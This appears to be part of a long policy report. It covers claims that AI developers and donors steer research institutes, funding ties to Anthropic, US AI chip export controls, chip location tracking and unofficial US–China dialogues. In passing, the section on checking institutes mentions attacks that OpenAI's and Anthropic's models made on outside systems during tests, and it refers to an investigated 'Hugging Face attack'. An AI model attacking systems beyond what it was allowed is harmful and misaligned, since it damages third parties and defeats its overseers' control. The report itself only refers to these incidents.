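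### The charge that developers steer researchers

Regulatory capture is a state of affairs in which rules come to serve a private interest instead of the public. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), a team from RAND and elsewhere, asked 17 experts how AI companies might bring it about. They published the results in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*

The experts mentioned agenda-setting most often, in 15 of the 17 interviews. A company sets the agenda when officials spend their time on the problems it prefers to discuss. Thirteen experts mentioned advocacy, such as lobbying, and ten described academic capture, in which companies influence the researchers whom officials consult. Nine mentioned control over the information officials receive. Seven mentioned the media, and seven mentioned status, which can lead officials to defer to people they admire. The experts mostly feared that industry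 influence would leave AI with no rules, weak rules, or rules that favoured some goals too heavily.

Applied to research institutes, the charge runs as follows:

1. Researchers want things that developers control, including unreleased models, data, co-authors and future jobs.
2. Developers can withhold these from anyone they choose.
3. Researchers know this and would rather not lose them.
4. They therefore avoid questions and conclusions that developers would dislike, even if nobody asks them to.

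The terms that OpenAI set for its embedded assessors support the first two premises. The third is plausible but hard to observe, because a researcher who drops an awkward question leaves no record. The conclusion holds more strongly for research that needs a developer's permission, such as a study of its internal monitoring, than for research that doesn't, such as a comparison of data centre costs in two countries. GovAI's researchers needed only published policies to criticise rules that let developers relax their safeguards in response to a rival.

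The interviews are evidence of which channels experts worry about, but they cannot measure how often a channel works. Ten mentions of academic capture could reflect ten separate experiences or one story that everyone had heard. The study also came from inside the field it examines, since Kevin Wei and Carson Ezell have both written papers with GovAI's Alan Chan. This helps them understand how research on AI companies is done, but may also make them somewhat reluctant to name colleagues as examples.

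### The charge that a network steers governments

Critics on the American right make nearly the opposite charge. In their account, philanthropists use researchers to push governments towards stricter rules. Its most defensible form has these premises:

1. A few donors supply most of the money for work on severe risks from AI.
2. Their money pays for research, fellowships, model testing, journalism and campaigns.
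3. Officials treat the organisations that receive it as independent of one another.
4. Officials therefore hear one outlook from several directions and mistake it for wide agreement.

This argument does not require a plot. Suppose five organisations each judge whether a proposed rule would reduce risk, and each is right 70% of the time. If they judge independently and all five approve, an official who began undecided should put the odds that the rule works at

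(0.7 ÷ 0.3)^5 ≈ 69 to 1.

If all five repeated one organisation's judgement, the odds would be only 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3 to 1. Real institutes fall between full independence and repetition, because they do their own research but start from similar assumptions and read the same papers.

Press reports make stronger claims. In a Washington Examiner investigation, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, Crozier (2026) claims that allies of Anthropic back organisations that warn about AI. In October The Stanford Review, a student publication, alleged a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. It connected the Hugging Face attack, an open letter from 1,300 employees of AI developers, Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and Amodei's essay calling for slower development. In a Blaze Media opinion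 column, *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC*, Wilcox (2026) added that Moskovitz's philanthropy helps fund the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which places fellows in newsrooms.

Some of the links are accurate and others are not.

| Alleged link | What the record shows |
|---|---|
| Coefficient funds Redwood Research, which helped investigate the Hugging Face attack | Correct. Its grant records list $36,566,000, awarded in November 2025 |
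| Moskovitz's philanthropy supports Tarbell | Correct at least for Transformer, which Tarbell publishes and which names Coefficient as its main funder |
| Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, used to work for Coefficient | Correct. She worked there when it was Open Philanthropy |
| Public First Action gets most of its money from Anthropic | Probably wrong. Anthropic's share is at most about 40% |
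| Two congressmen who introduced AI bills took donations from Anthropic | Misleading. Companies cannot give to federal candidates, so such totals come from employees or a company's PAC |
| Jaan Tallinn founded and leads the Future of Life Institute | Partly wrong. He is one of five founders, and another, Max Tegmark, has long been its public face |

The 40% figure comes from the group's own announcements. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (30 June 2026) reports the group's statement that it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million from Anthropic. Anthropic's second gift brought the company's contribution to $40 million and the group's total to at least $100 million.

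The Stanford Review's best evidence of planning concerns Coxon. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before he announced his resignation on X, from an account less than a week old with no followers. Wilcox cites later reporting that a communications firm had been seeking interviews for Coxon. Someone probably planned the publicity for his resignation.

That does not show that anyone planned the rest. Members of Congress introduced their bills in July, weeks before Coxon resigned. OpenAI chose METR and Redwood as investigators, and it had no obvious reason to help a network close to its main competitor. Peter Haas's theory of expert influence offers a simpler explanation for the order of events, in which a shock led people already worried about AI to act at once and gave officials a reason to listen.

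Another problem with tracing personal and financial links is that the method would suggest coordination on the other side too. Andreessen and Horowitz fund both Leading the Future and Fairshake, a super PAC for the cryptocurrency industry, and the political strategist Josh Vlasto works for both groups. Such connections are common in a small professional world. They show that people could have coordinated, but showing that they did would require messages, contracts or testimony.

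One accusation against Anthropic combines the two capture charges. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that critics accuse the company of using regulation to hinder competitors. Amodei and Anthropic say their concern is authentic. Anthropic supports mandatory testing, independent evaluation, and giving governments the power to block dangerous models. These rules would burden Anthropic too, though a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can afford compliance more easily than a start-up. Its motives could also be mixed, and officials can judge a proposed rule on its merits without determining what those motives are.

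### How a community comes to agree

*Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024), published in First Monday, offers a better explanation of how people can reach the same view without being told to. It is an ethnographic study of the overlapping communities interested in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be a moral priority. Ahmed and colleagues examined the community's epistemic culture, the shared habits through which a group decides what counts as knowledge, in online forums, career advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. They argued that the community's recruitment and research reinforce each other.

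Readers vote on posts on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, where much of the discussion of AI risk began, and votes from established users can count for more. Newcomers soon see which arguments the regulars respect. They may get career advice from 80,000 Hours and then apply to organisations whose staff read the same forums. Each step is voluntary and often useful, but people who reject the basic outlook tend to leave along the way.

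When evidence is thin, a researcher forecasting the probability of a catastrophe may reasonably ask well-informed colleagues for their estimates. If others cite the average without saying who answered, readers may mistake the group's shared judgement for a measurement. Prize competitions invite criticism, but the funder usually sets the question and chooses the judges. A contest for the best argument about when human-level AI will arrive, for example, leaves little room for someone who thinks the question distracts from how employers use AI today.

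The study explains a mechanism but does not measure its strength. It does not show what share of researchers hold each belief, or whether AI safety is more insular than a field like macroeconomics, which also has its own seminars, prizes and career ladders. It also does not trace an idea from a forum into a law. The field has grown and changed a great deal since the study was done.

A shared belief can also be right, and events eventually test forecasts. GovAI researchers and partners asked specialists and forecasters when language models would reach certain biological capabilities. The models had already crossed thresholds that the experts did not expect until after 2030. This underestimate counts against the idea that expert forecasts in this area always exaggerate AI's progress.

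Outside checking is scarce in some of the field's technical work. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) classified ten papers on keeping AI systems aligned with human intentions. None cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim. The sample is small, so the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%. Navaie also classified all the papers himself.

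### The Anthropic stake

Coefficient's main donors have a financial connection to Anthropic. The company named Moskovitz among the investors when it announced its first large funding round in May 2021. Jaan Tallinn led the round. Eric Schmidt, who later set up the geopolitics-focused Special Competitive Studies Project, also took part, so the connection is not limited to risk-focused funders.

The size of Moskovitz and Tuna's stake is much less certain. Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz*, a page on an unofficial reference site, states that the couple moved a $500 million stake into a non-profit vehicle in 2025. Estimates of their total holding are guesses. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $183 billion that September, and Wilcox puts its value when it listed on the stock market in 2026 at roughly $1.5 trillion. If nobody has sold the shares, and ignoring the effect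 of new shares issued since, the $500 million stake would now be worth

- $500 million × (1,500 ÷ 61.5) ≈ $12 billion at the March price, or
- $500 million × (1,500 ÷ 183) ≈ $4 billion at the September price.

The higher figure is more than Coefficient had given away in total by September 2026. The listing may not settle the matter, because an American prospectus has to name outside investors only if they own more than 5% of a class of voting shares. A stake that size would be worth tens of billions of dollars at this valuation.

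A funder's stake in Anthropic brings little control over the company. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, one special share gives the company's seven founders 50.1% of the votes on general matters, while the Long-Term Benefit Trust controls a majority of board seats. The concern is therefore how Anthropic's share price affects future grants.

Moskovitz and Tuna should not profit personally from the shares they moved to a non-profit, but grantees still have an interest in the shares' value, because the proceeds will presumably pay for grants. If a critical report lowered Anthropic's value by 1%, a $4 billion holding would lose $40 million, slightly more than Coefficient's grant to Redwood. One report would rarely lower the value that much, and a fall would not reduce grants already awarded. But a researcher who hopes for future grants has some reason to want Anthropic to do well.

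Redwood helped investigate OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, so its donors' financial interest in Anthropic could have biased it towards harsh findings. No public evidence suggests that it did. A grantee that assesses Anthropic faces pressure to be lenient, and its assessment should disclose the donors' stake.

TNW concludes that outside scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' valuations. If AI shares fell sharply, the budget for checking AI systems would shrink, and developers might cut their own safety spending at the same time. This dependence will probably grow. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees would together hold about $370 billion for philanthropy. If they gave away 10% of it each year, that would be $37 billion.

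Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The pledges are not binding, and some of the money will go to causes such as malaria nets. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. He led the 2026 revision of Anthropic's safety framework, which calls for reviewers with no financial interest in the company. He has noted that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for non-profits that might do these reviews.

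Staff also move between the two organisations. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith described his move to help design the character of Anthropic's models. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Semafor that it was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and did not share the personal stakes in the dispute between Anthropic and OpenAI. He also said he had no idea how much Anthropic's newly rich employees would give through it.

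### How institutes and funders reply

Some grantees criticise their funders' allies. Transformer, a Coefficient grantee, accused Public First Action, whose aims many of Coefficient's grantees share, of hiding its donors while demanding transparency from AI companies. It also published the argument that money from Anthropic's employees could lead non-profits to criticise the company less. These articles do not, however, show what happens to groups that Coefficient never funds. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of serving Anthropic's interests and refusing to fund her organisation for that reason. Coefficient could instead have judged that protests do little to reduce risk, and an outsider cannot tell which explanation is right.

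Institutes also cite their mix of donors as evidence of independence. A second funder protects that independence most if it would keep giving after the institute offended the first. GovAI's funding is less varied in this sense than its list of donors suggests, because the main donors behind Coefficient and the Survival and Flourishing Fund both invested in Anthropic in 2021 and both worry about long-term risk. A cap on any one donor's share would be a stronger safeguard. GiveWell (2017), the charity evaluator from which Coefficient grew, limits support from Coefficient and Good Ventures to 20% of its operating expenses. Under the same rule, GovAI could have accepted about $2.4 million from them in 2025.

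Such a cap would be expensive for most institutes, because few foundations outside this circle fund research on AI risk. An institute that turned down Coefficient's money might have to shrink. Berger defends philanthropy on the grounds that it can pay for expertise before governments are ready to regulate. Redwood's investigation partly supports him, since no government had a team on site in Redwood's place.

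Rules on gifts and recusal address narrower conflicts of interest. METR refuses money from AI companies, their executives and anyone it works with directly on major risk decisions. It told Transformer that it is stricter in practice and has turned down donations to protect its impartiality. Tarbell refuses gifts from AI developers and their employees. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had not published a policy on gifts from developers' staff when Transformer examined the issue.

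Recusal works best when one person has a conflict over one decision, as when Jason Matheny gave up his seat on Anthropic's trust while leading RAND. It cannot work when a funder's grants support the whole organisation, because everyone shares the conflict and nobody would be left to do the work. The institute can then offer only disclosure, editorial independence written into the grant agreement, and enough money in reserve to survive losing the donor.

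### Checks for any institute

The following checks take a reader an hour or two. GovAI is the example because it publishes more about itself than many institutes do.

| Check | Where to look | Result for GovAI |
|---|---|---|
| What share of income comes from the largest donor? | Annual accounts, the funder's grants database | It names its main donors but not their shares |
| Does that donor have money in a developer? | Funding announcements, prospectuses | Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic |
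| May developers or their staff donate? | The institute's gift policy | Its 2025 report mentions no rule |
| Who is on the board, and what else do they do? | The institute's website, their other employers | It names five directors, including two former directors of OpenAI |
| Do papers name the authors' employers and anyone who could change the text? | The paper's first page and acknowledgements | Its annual list of papers leaves out employers |
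| Has it published something a funder or partner would dislike? | Its publications, compared with the funder's stated views | It criticised a practice found in developers' own safety policies |

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, the two former OpenAI directors, both voted to remove Sam Altman in 2023. Their presence at GovAI does not fit the charge that developers steer it, but readers of its work on OpenAI should know about this connection.

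A missing policy is a reason to ask the institute about it, and the institute may have a good answer. An institute that discloses everything can still produce poor research. Readers who suspect that the Anthropic stake affects an institute's work can compare how it covers the attacks that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models made on outside systems during tests. OpenAI's incident was much larger and deserved more attention, but an institute that examined it in detail and ignored Anthropic's should be able to explain why.

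## Geopolitics-focused institutes and the controls on AI chips

In October 2022 the US government restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Analysts at geopolitics-focused institutes had argued for parts of this policy for almost three years, and some had joined the government before it acted. Since then the institutes have defended the controls, criticised them and proposed ways to enforce them.

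### How geopolitics-focused institutes work

These institutes employ many former officials. Kevin Wolf ran export controls at the Commerce Department under President Obama and joined CSET as a senior fellow in 2022. Emily Kilcrease of CNAS is a former US trade official. *'An Act of War'* (Palmer, 2023) quotes her as saying that the government had identified key areas of technology in which China "should not advance". Former officials know which office writes a rule and what evidence it will need. They may also be slow to admit that a policy they helped make has failed.

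CSET translates and publishes Chinese government documents. Its analysts have also searched the Chinese military's public purchase records, and in a 2022 study CSET reported that the military relies on American technology, and on factories in Taiwan and South Korea, for its AI chips. American companies had designed nearly all of the 97 chips the study identified, though secret purchases would not appear in such records. CSET also studies supply chains by breaking chipmaking into stages and finding which countries dominate each one, as Khan (2021) did in *The Semiconductor Supply Chain*.

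CSIS and RAND run war games, in which players act as governments and a separate team works out the consequences of their decisions. For a 2025 report, CSIS played out a Chinese blockade of Taiwan 26 times. In an exercise that RAND described the same year, players acting as senior American officials had to respond to cyberattacks by AI systems of unknown origin. A game can expose a gap in a plan, but its outcome depends partly on the designers' rules.

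The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) specialises in bringing politicians and executives together. Two senators were among the leaders of its commission on fusion energy, which reported in 2025 and included people from industry. The industry members know what a proposal would cost, but they may also hope to sell something to the government.

### The argument for controlling chips

Khan and Flynn (2020), in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, set out much of the case for using the supply chain against a rival. Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

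1. Advanced AI requires large numbers of advanced chips.
2. Very few firms can make those chips, or the machines needed to produce them.
3. The governments that have power over these firms can stop the sales and catch most cheating.
4. Slowing the rival is worth what it costs.

Chips with smaller transistors do more calculations for the same money and electricity. A company can train a large model on older chips, but it needs more of them and pays more for power. Critics of the controls reply that better methods can make up for worse hardware. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* cites DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model that nearly matched OpenAI's o1 at reasoning without the best American chips. But DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 on Nvidia's H800, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. More efficient methods also help American developers, who can apply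 them to more chips.

There is strong evidence that few firms can make these chips. Khan and Flynn counted 94 companies that could make, or planned to make, chips with the 180-nanometre transistors of 1999. For the 5-nanometre chips of 2020 they counted three, and only two of these, TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea, were already producing them. American, Dutch and Japanese firms held over 90% of the market for chipmaking equipment, and Chinese firms about 2%. The Dutch company ASML was the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon.

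The main objection to the controls is that China can replace foreign suppliers. A Chinese factory that fears losing its American machines has a reason to buy inferior Chinese ones, and the Chinese toolmaker can use the revenue to improve them. According to a think-tank paper republished by The Republic of Agora (2024), the controls have sped this up, and Chinese factories are removing American toolmakers from their supply chains. However, China's drive for independence began before the controls. Khan and Flynn reported in 2020 that Beijing already planned to spend $150 billion on its chip industry over ten years.

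Enforcement is difficult because chips are small, valuable and easy to resell through intermediaries. Chinese companies can also rent computing power abroad without importing chips. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) draws lessons from CoCom, the body through which Western countries restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc. CoCom's list of banned goods kept growing, which weakened enforcement and encouraged members to depart from the agreed controls, and the Soviet Union still obtained key technologies.

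The last premise is that lost sales would leave companies with less money for research. Khan and Flynn expected equipment makers to lose little or no revenue in the long run. They reasoned that the world needs a certain number of chips, so if China could not build a factory, someone would build it elsewhere and buy the same machines. This reasoning fits ASML better than Nvidia, because a Chinese company that cannot buy Nvidia's chips may buy Huawei's instead. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that the controls give Huawei a protected home market in which to improve, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*.

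Khan and Flynn had foreseen this risk. They wanted to deny China chipmaking machines but keep selling it chips for peaceful commercial use, so that Chinese buyers would have less reason to support domestic chip factories.

### From CSET's papers to the 2022 rule

CSET had been open for less than a year when it published *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* (Khan, 2019), which identified lithography equipment as a key constraint on China's ability to make advanced chips. In January 2021, *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021) proposed that the United States and its allies normally refuse export licences for the most advanced lithography machines, certain materials and factory software. For chips, Khan proposed stricter limits only on dangerous uses and on buyers such as the Chinese military. He also advised against acting alone where other countries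 could supply the same goods.

Khan became a director for technology and national security at the White House National Security Council in April 2021. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, and Tarun Chhabra, a former CSET senior fellow, also worked at the White House. Alan Estevez took charge of export controls at the Commerce Department in spring 2022. Soon afterwards, according to *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future*, Chhabra and Matheny told him over breakfast that they were planning something big and would need his help.

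On 16 September 2022 the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, announced the change of strategy at an SCSP summit (Steinfeld, 2025). The United States had previously tried to block exports that served military purposes or threatened its lead in certain technologies. Sullivan now said that it had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" (CNAS, *The Illusion of Controls*, 2023). The Commerce Department announced the new rule on 7 October (*The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase* gives a legal account). Estevez explained the rule at a CNAS event on 27 October (transcript in CNAS, *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez*, 2022).

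The institutes' role in the chip controls is better documented than their role in compute thresholds. CSET published the idea first, and some of its people then held the relevant jobs. But no public draft shows what Khan or Matheny wrote, and the rule differed from Khan's advice in two important ways. It restricted the best AI chips for all buyers in China, including commercial ones, and the United States imposed it before the Netherlands and Japan had agreed to matching controls.

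It is also unclear how much would have happened without CSET. Khan and Flynn note in their paper that the Dutch government had already declined to renew ASML's licence to ship an EUV machine to China, so governments had begun to use the most important chokepoint. The first Trump administration had also restricted Huawei's access to chips. CSET's researchers probably helped officials see which other machines mattered, but the wish to slow China had many sources.

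The institutes did not all agree on the result. *The Illusion of Controls*, which CNAS carried three months after the rule, was sceptical. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* accepts the security case for keeping the most advanced chip technology from China but describes an all-out Chinese effort to stop depending on foreign suppliers.

### Revisions and reversals

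| Date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls on advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Controls extended to many more chips and machines | Tighter |
| December 2024 and January 2025 | More controls, including the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences worldwide | Tighter on paper |
| August 2025 | Nvidia may sell its H20 chip to China and give the government 15% of the revenue | Looser |
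| December 2025 | Nvidia may sell the faster H200 to approved Chinese customers, for a 25% share | Looser |
| November 2026 | Licences for chips in foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies | Tighter |

The first revision closed a gap that Nvidia had found within weeks. The 2022 rule covered chips that combined high processing power with fast connections to other chips, so Nvidia slowed the connections and kept selling. CSIS (2025) quotes the Commerce Department's judgement that these modified chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

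Policy became much less predictable under President Trump. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) describes how Jensen Huang bypassed the bureaucracy and made deals directly with the president, and quotes a former official who said that export controls "aren't in vogue". *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (Esposito and Sergi, 2026) describes a three-way standoff by April 2026 between Congress, the White House and the chip industry. CSET's analysis had helped most when people who knew it well held White House posts, but a chief executive with direct access to the president could now have more influence.

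Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. Tencent could buy 150,000 of them and Alibaba 75,000. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since stopped H200 shipments to China.

The November 2026 rule deals with rented computing power. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes much closer scrutiny of sales to foreign data centres. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), exporters need a licence for any data centre worldwide that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. They also need one for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates. The rule formally ended the AI Diffusion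 Rule, which the government had never enforced.

The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each value it processes. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so the limit corresponds to

12,000,000 ÷ (1,980 × 8) ≈ 760 chips.

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a similar figure of 750 chips. Running at 40% of their top 16-bit speed, they would take about a year to perform 10^25 operations, the EU's compute threshold. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough chips for a smaller model without triggering the rule.

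Khan had included limits on cloud computing among his options in 2021. According to the text of the new rule, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting. No research organisation has a documented role in that work.

### Have the controls worked?

Supporters of the controls can point to the limits of Chinese chip manufacturing. Khan and Flynn predicted in 2020 that, without EUV machines, Chinese factories would not get beyond 7 nanometres for the foreseeable future. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, reached that level, and Huawei sold a phone with one of SMIC's 7-nanometre chips in 2023. Huawei's newest phone chip at the end of 2025 was more advanced but still fell short of the 5-nanometre chips that TSMC had mass-produced in 2020. This is good evidence that the Dutch refusal to export EUV machines slowed China, but weaker evidence for the American rule of 2022, which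 came later.

Supply figures also support the case for the controls. Jeffrey Kessler, who took over export controls at the Commerce Department in 2025, told Congress in June that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. He had a reason to present the controls as effective, but Chinese companies later won approval to buy more than four times that number of chips from American firms, so domestic supply probably did not meet their needs.

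Critics can reply that many chips got past the controls. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* cites allegations that Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC. Huawei's 910C processor combines two such chips, so 2 million would be enough for about a million processors, or five years of production at Kessler's rate. If the allegations are true, one enforcement failure undid much of what the equipment controls had achieved.

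Smuggling of finished chips is harder to measure. A CNAS paper from June 2025 estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because the researchers had to rely on news reports, online listings and other indirect evidence. Nvidia has called the proven cases "a drop in the ocean" compared with China's existing computing capacity, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). But on 1 December 2026 Huang conceded under oath that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China, The Business Times reports.

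The 880,000 chips that Commerce approved are about six times the number CNAS estimates are smuggled in a year. If Nvidia and AMD had shipped them all, the decision to allow sales would have mattered more than any likely improvement in catching smugglers.

Nvidia's revenue from Chinese data centres was near zero by August 2026, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. ASML, however, still expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China, so Khan and Flynn's claim that equipment makers could manage without Chinese customers remains largely untested.

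The evidence is weakest on AI itself, because nobody can observe how good Chinese models would have been with unlimited chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than money, which supports the view that the controls hurt. By the end of her term, Gina Raimondo, who was responsible for the 2022 rule as commerce secretary, called trying to hold China back "a fool's errand" and the controls "speed bumps", according to *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future*.

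### Chips that report their location

Several researchers have proposed using the chips themselves to help enforce the controls. In January 2024 CNAS published a report on security features that manufacturers could build into AI chips. One of its authors, Onni Aarne, worked at the risk-focused IAPS, so the idea came from both geopolitics-focused and risk-focused institutes. IAPS then examined location checks in more detail.

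Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains how a location check works. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, which replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity. The server measures how long the reply takes. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond, so the chip can be at most 150 km away for each millisecond the round trip takes.

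Suppose a company in southern Malaysia has bought the chip and the server is in Singapore. If the reply arrives within 5 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 750 km from the server. Hainan, in the far south of China, is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, since the network may be busy, so the method needs servers close to the chips.

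IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software system of this kind would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that the software check reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. Other methods also have weaknesses, as in-person inspections take more staff and a smuggler could fake a video tour. IAPS suggests using the software check first and sending inspectors when something looks wrong. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* admits that a smuggler can fool software more easily than a tamper-proof part of the chip, but argues that faking the location of thousands of chips would still be hard.

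The proposal reached Congress in 2025. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who had designed chips, wanted rules to track chips and to stop unlicensed ones from starting up (Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*). He and seven colleagues introduced the Chip Security Act in the House on 15 May (Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). The bill would make chips easier to find but would not disable stolen ones. A draft published by the House Rules Committee accepts several "chip security mechanisms", including inspections, company certifications and "ping-based location verification".

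The last of these closely resembles what IAPS had described a year earlier, and the bill came after the institutes' reports. This suggests that the institutes influenced the bill, but Foster had the expertise to think of the idea himself, and no published record shows who supplied the wording.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. In September, CSET found that checks by signal were also the cheapest option, Infobae reports. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require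 some cloud companies outside the United States to use its own tracking software, which makes it hard to defend the association's claim that the requirements may be infeasible.

### The defence bill

Congress passes a defence authorisation bill every year, so legislators try to attach measures that might fail alone. In 2025 Nvidia and the White House got Senator Jim Banks's GAIN AI Act removed from the final bill. In July 2026 senators tried again with three measures, which Beijing denounced as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

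| Measure | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and their equals to China, and give Congress more say over exports |
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad |
| Match Act | Press allies to stop selling China advanced chipmaking equipment, and apply American controls abroad if talks fail |

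*US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that a House committee approved the Overwatch Act by 42 votes to 2 in January, but that the House's defence bill contained nothing comparable. The measures still needed support from the leaders of both chambers.

They gained it after a scandal at Nvidia. On 29 October The New York Times reported that American intelligence officials considered a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer of Nvidia, a Chinese intelligence asset close to Huang. American authorities were already investigating Megaspeed over suspected chip smuggling. Huang says he never believed she was a spy, and Beijing rejects the allegation. Huang resigned on 12 November, and the board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump lobbied for his return. Democrats had won both chambers of the next Congress, and their House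 leader, Hakeem Jeffries, promised to work to keep the chip provisions, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the three measures needed to enter the final bill. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the measures had changed little. Toolmakers won one concession, which would let them service restricted machines in China with American permission instead of facing an outright ban. The Overwatch Act would block Blackwell sales for at least 18 months, whereas a draft circulated in November would have banned them permanently.

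The measures are not yet law. Both chambers still have to pass the defence bill and the president has to sign it. His administration helped to draft parts of the measures but had not endorsed them as of November.

Think tanks had published the case for tracking chips almost three years before Congress came close to requiring it. Their work meant that legislators had a proposal ready when the scandal broke, but it had not been enough to save the GAIN AI Act a year earlier. The scandal and the election are more likely to have changed the outcome.

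If the bill passes, the Commerce Department will have to choose how to track the chips. The text that a House committee approved in March gave the department up to a year and made inspections only one of several options. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a critique by a writer with no legal training, points out that the text called for "periodic" inspections rather than surprise ones, so a smuggler could move chips back before the inspectors arrived. The department could require surprise visits in its own rules, but The Business Times reports that both parties consider its export agency short of experts.

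## Unofficial dialogues between countries

American and Chinese experts kept meeting to discuss the dangers of AI while their governments fought over chip exports. They met mostly in unofficial dialogues, which are talks between experts from different countries who have no authority to negotiate. Diplomats call these talks track two and official negotiations track one. If officials also attend in a private capacity, the talks are track 1.5.

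The best-known precedent is the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear arms control from 1957. *International AI safety dialogues* (2023), by Oliver Guest and Michael Aird, who worked at IAPS, and Fynn Heide, who worked at GovAI, draws on Pugwash and on mediators' handbooks to advise people who organise talks about AI.

### How a dialogue works

Think tanks, university centres or non-profits usually convene these dialogues. They raise money, choose a venue and decide whom to invite, and any of these choices can make one side suspicious. Pugwash lost credibility in the United States because much of its money came from Cyrus Eaton, whom Americans saw as biased towards communism. Guest and colleagues recommend funders who are neither hawkish nor dovish towards the countries involved, and a venue in a place that has fairly good relations with both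 sides, such as Singapore or Switzerland.

Good participants know people in power at home but can look beyond their government's position. They speak only for themselves, though this is less true of Chinese participants, because their government has more influence over universities and companies. This influence may limit what they can say, but may also make their views a better guide to what Beijing would accept.

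A facilitator chairs the discussion, supplies research findings and points out misunderstandings. In one case, two groups each believed that politics was messy on their own side and orderly on the other, so each waited for the other to act first. The mediator, Peter Jones, pointed this out and broke the deadlock.

Participants often agree to the Chatham House Rule, which lets them use what they hear but not reveal who said it. The conveners decide whether to publish participants' names and a summary, called a readout. Withholding names protects people whose careers could suffer, but publishing well-known names makes a joint statement more credible. Conveners can compromise by naming only some participants.

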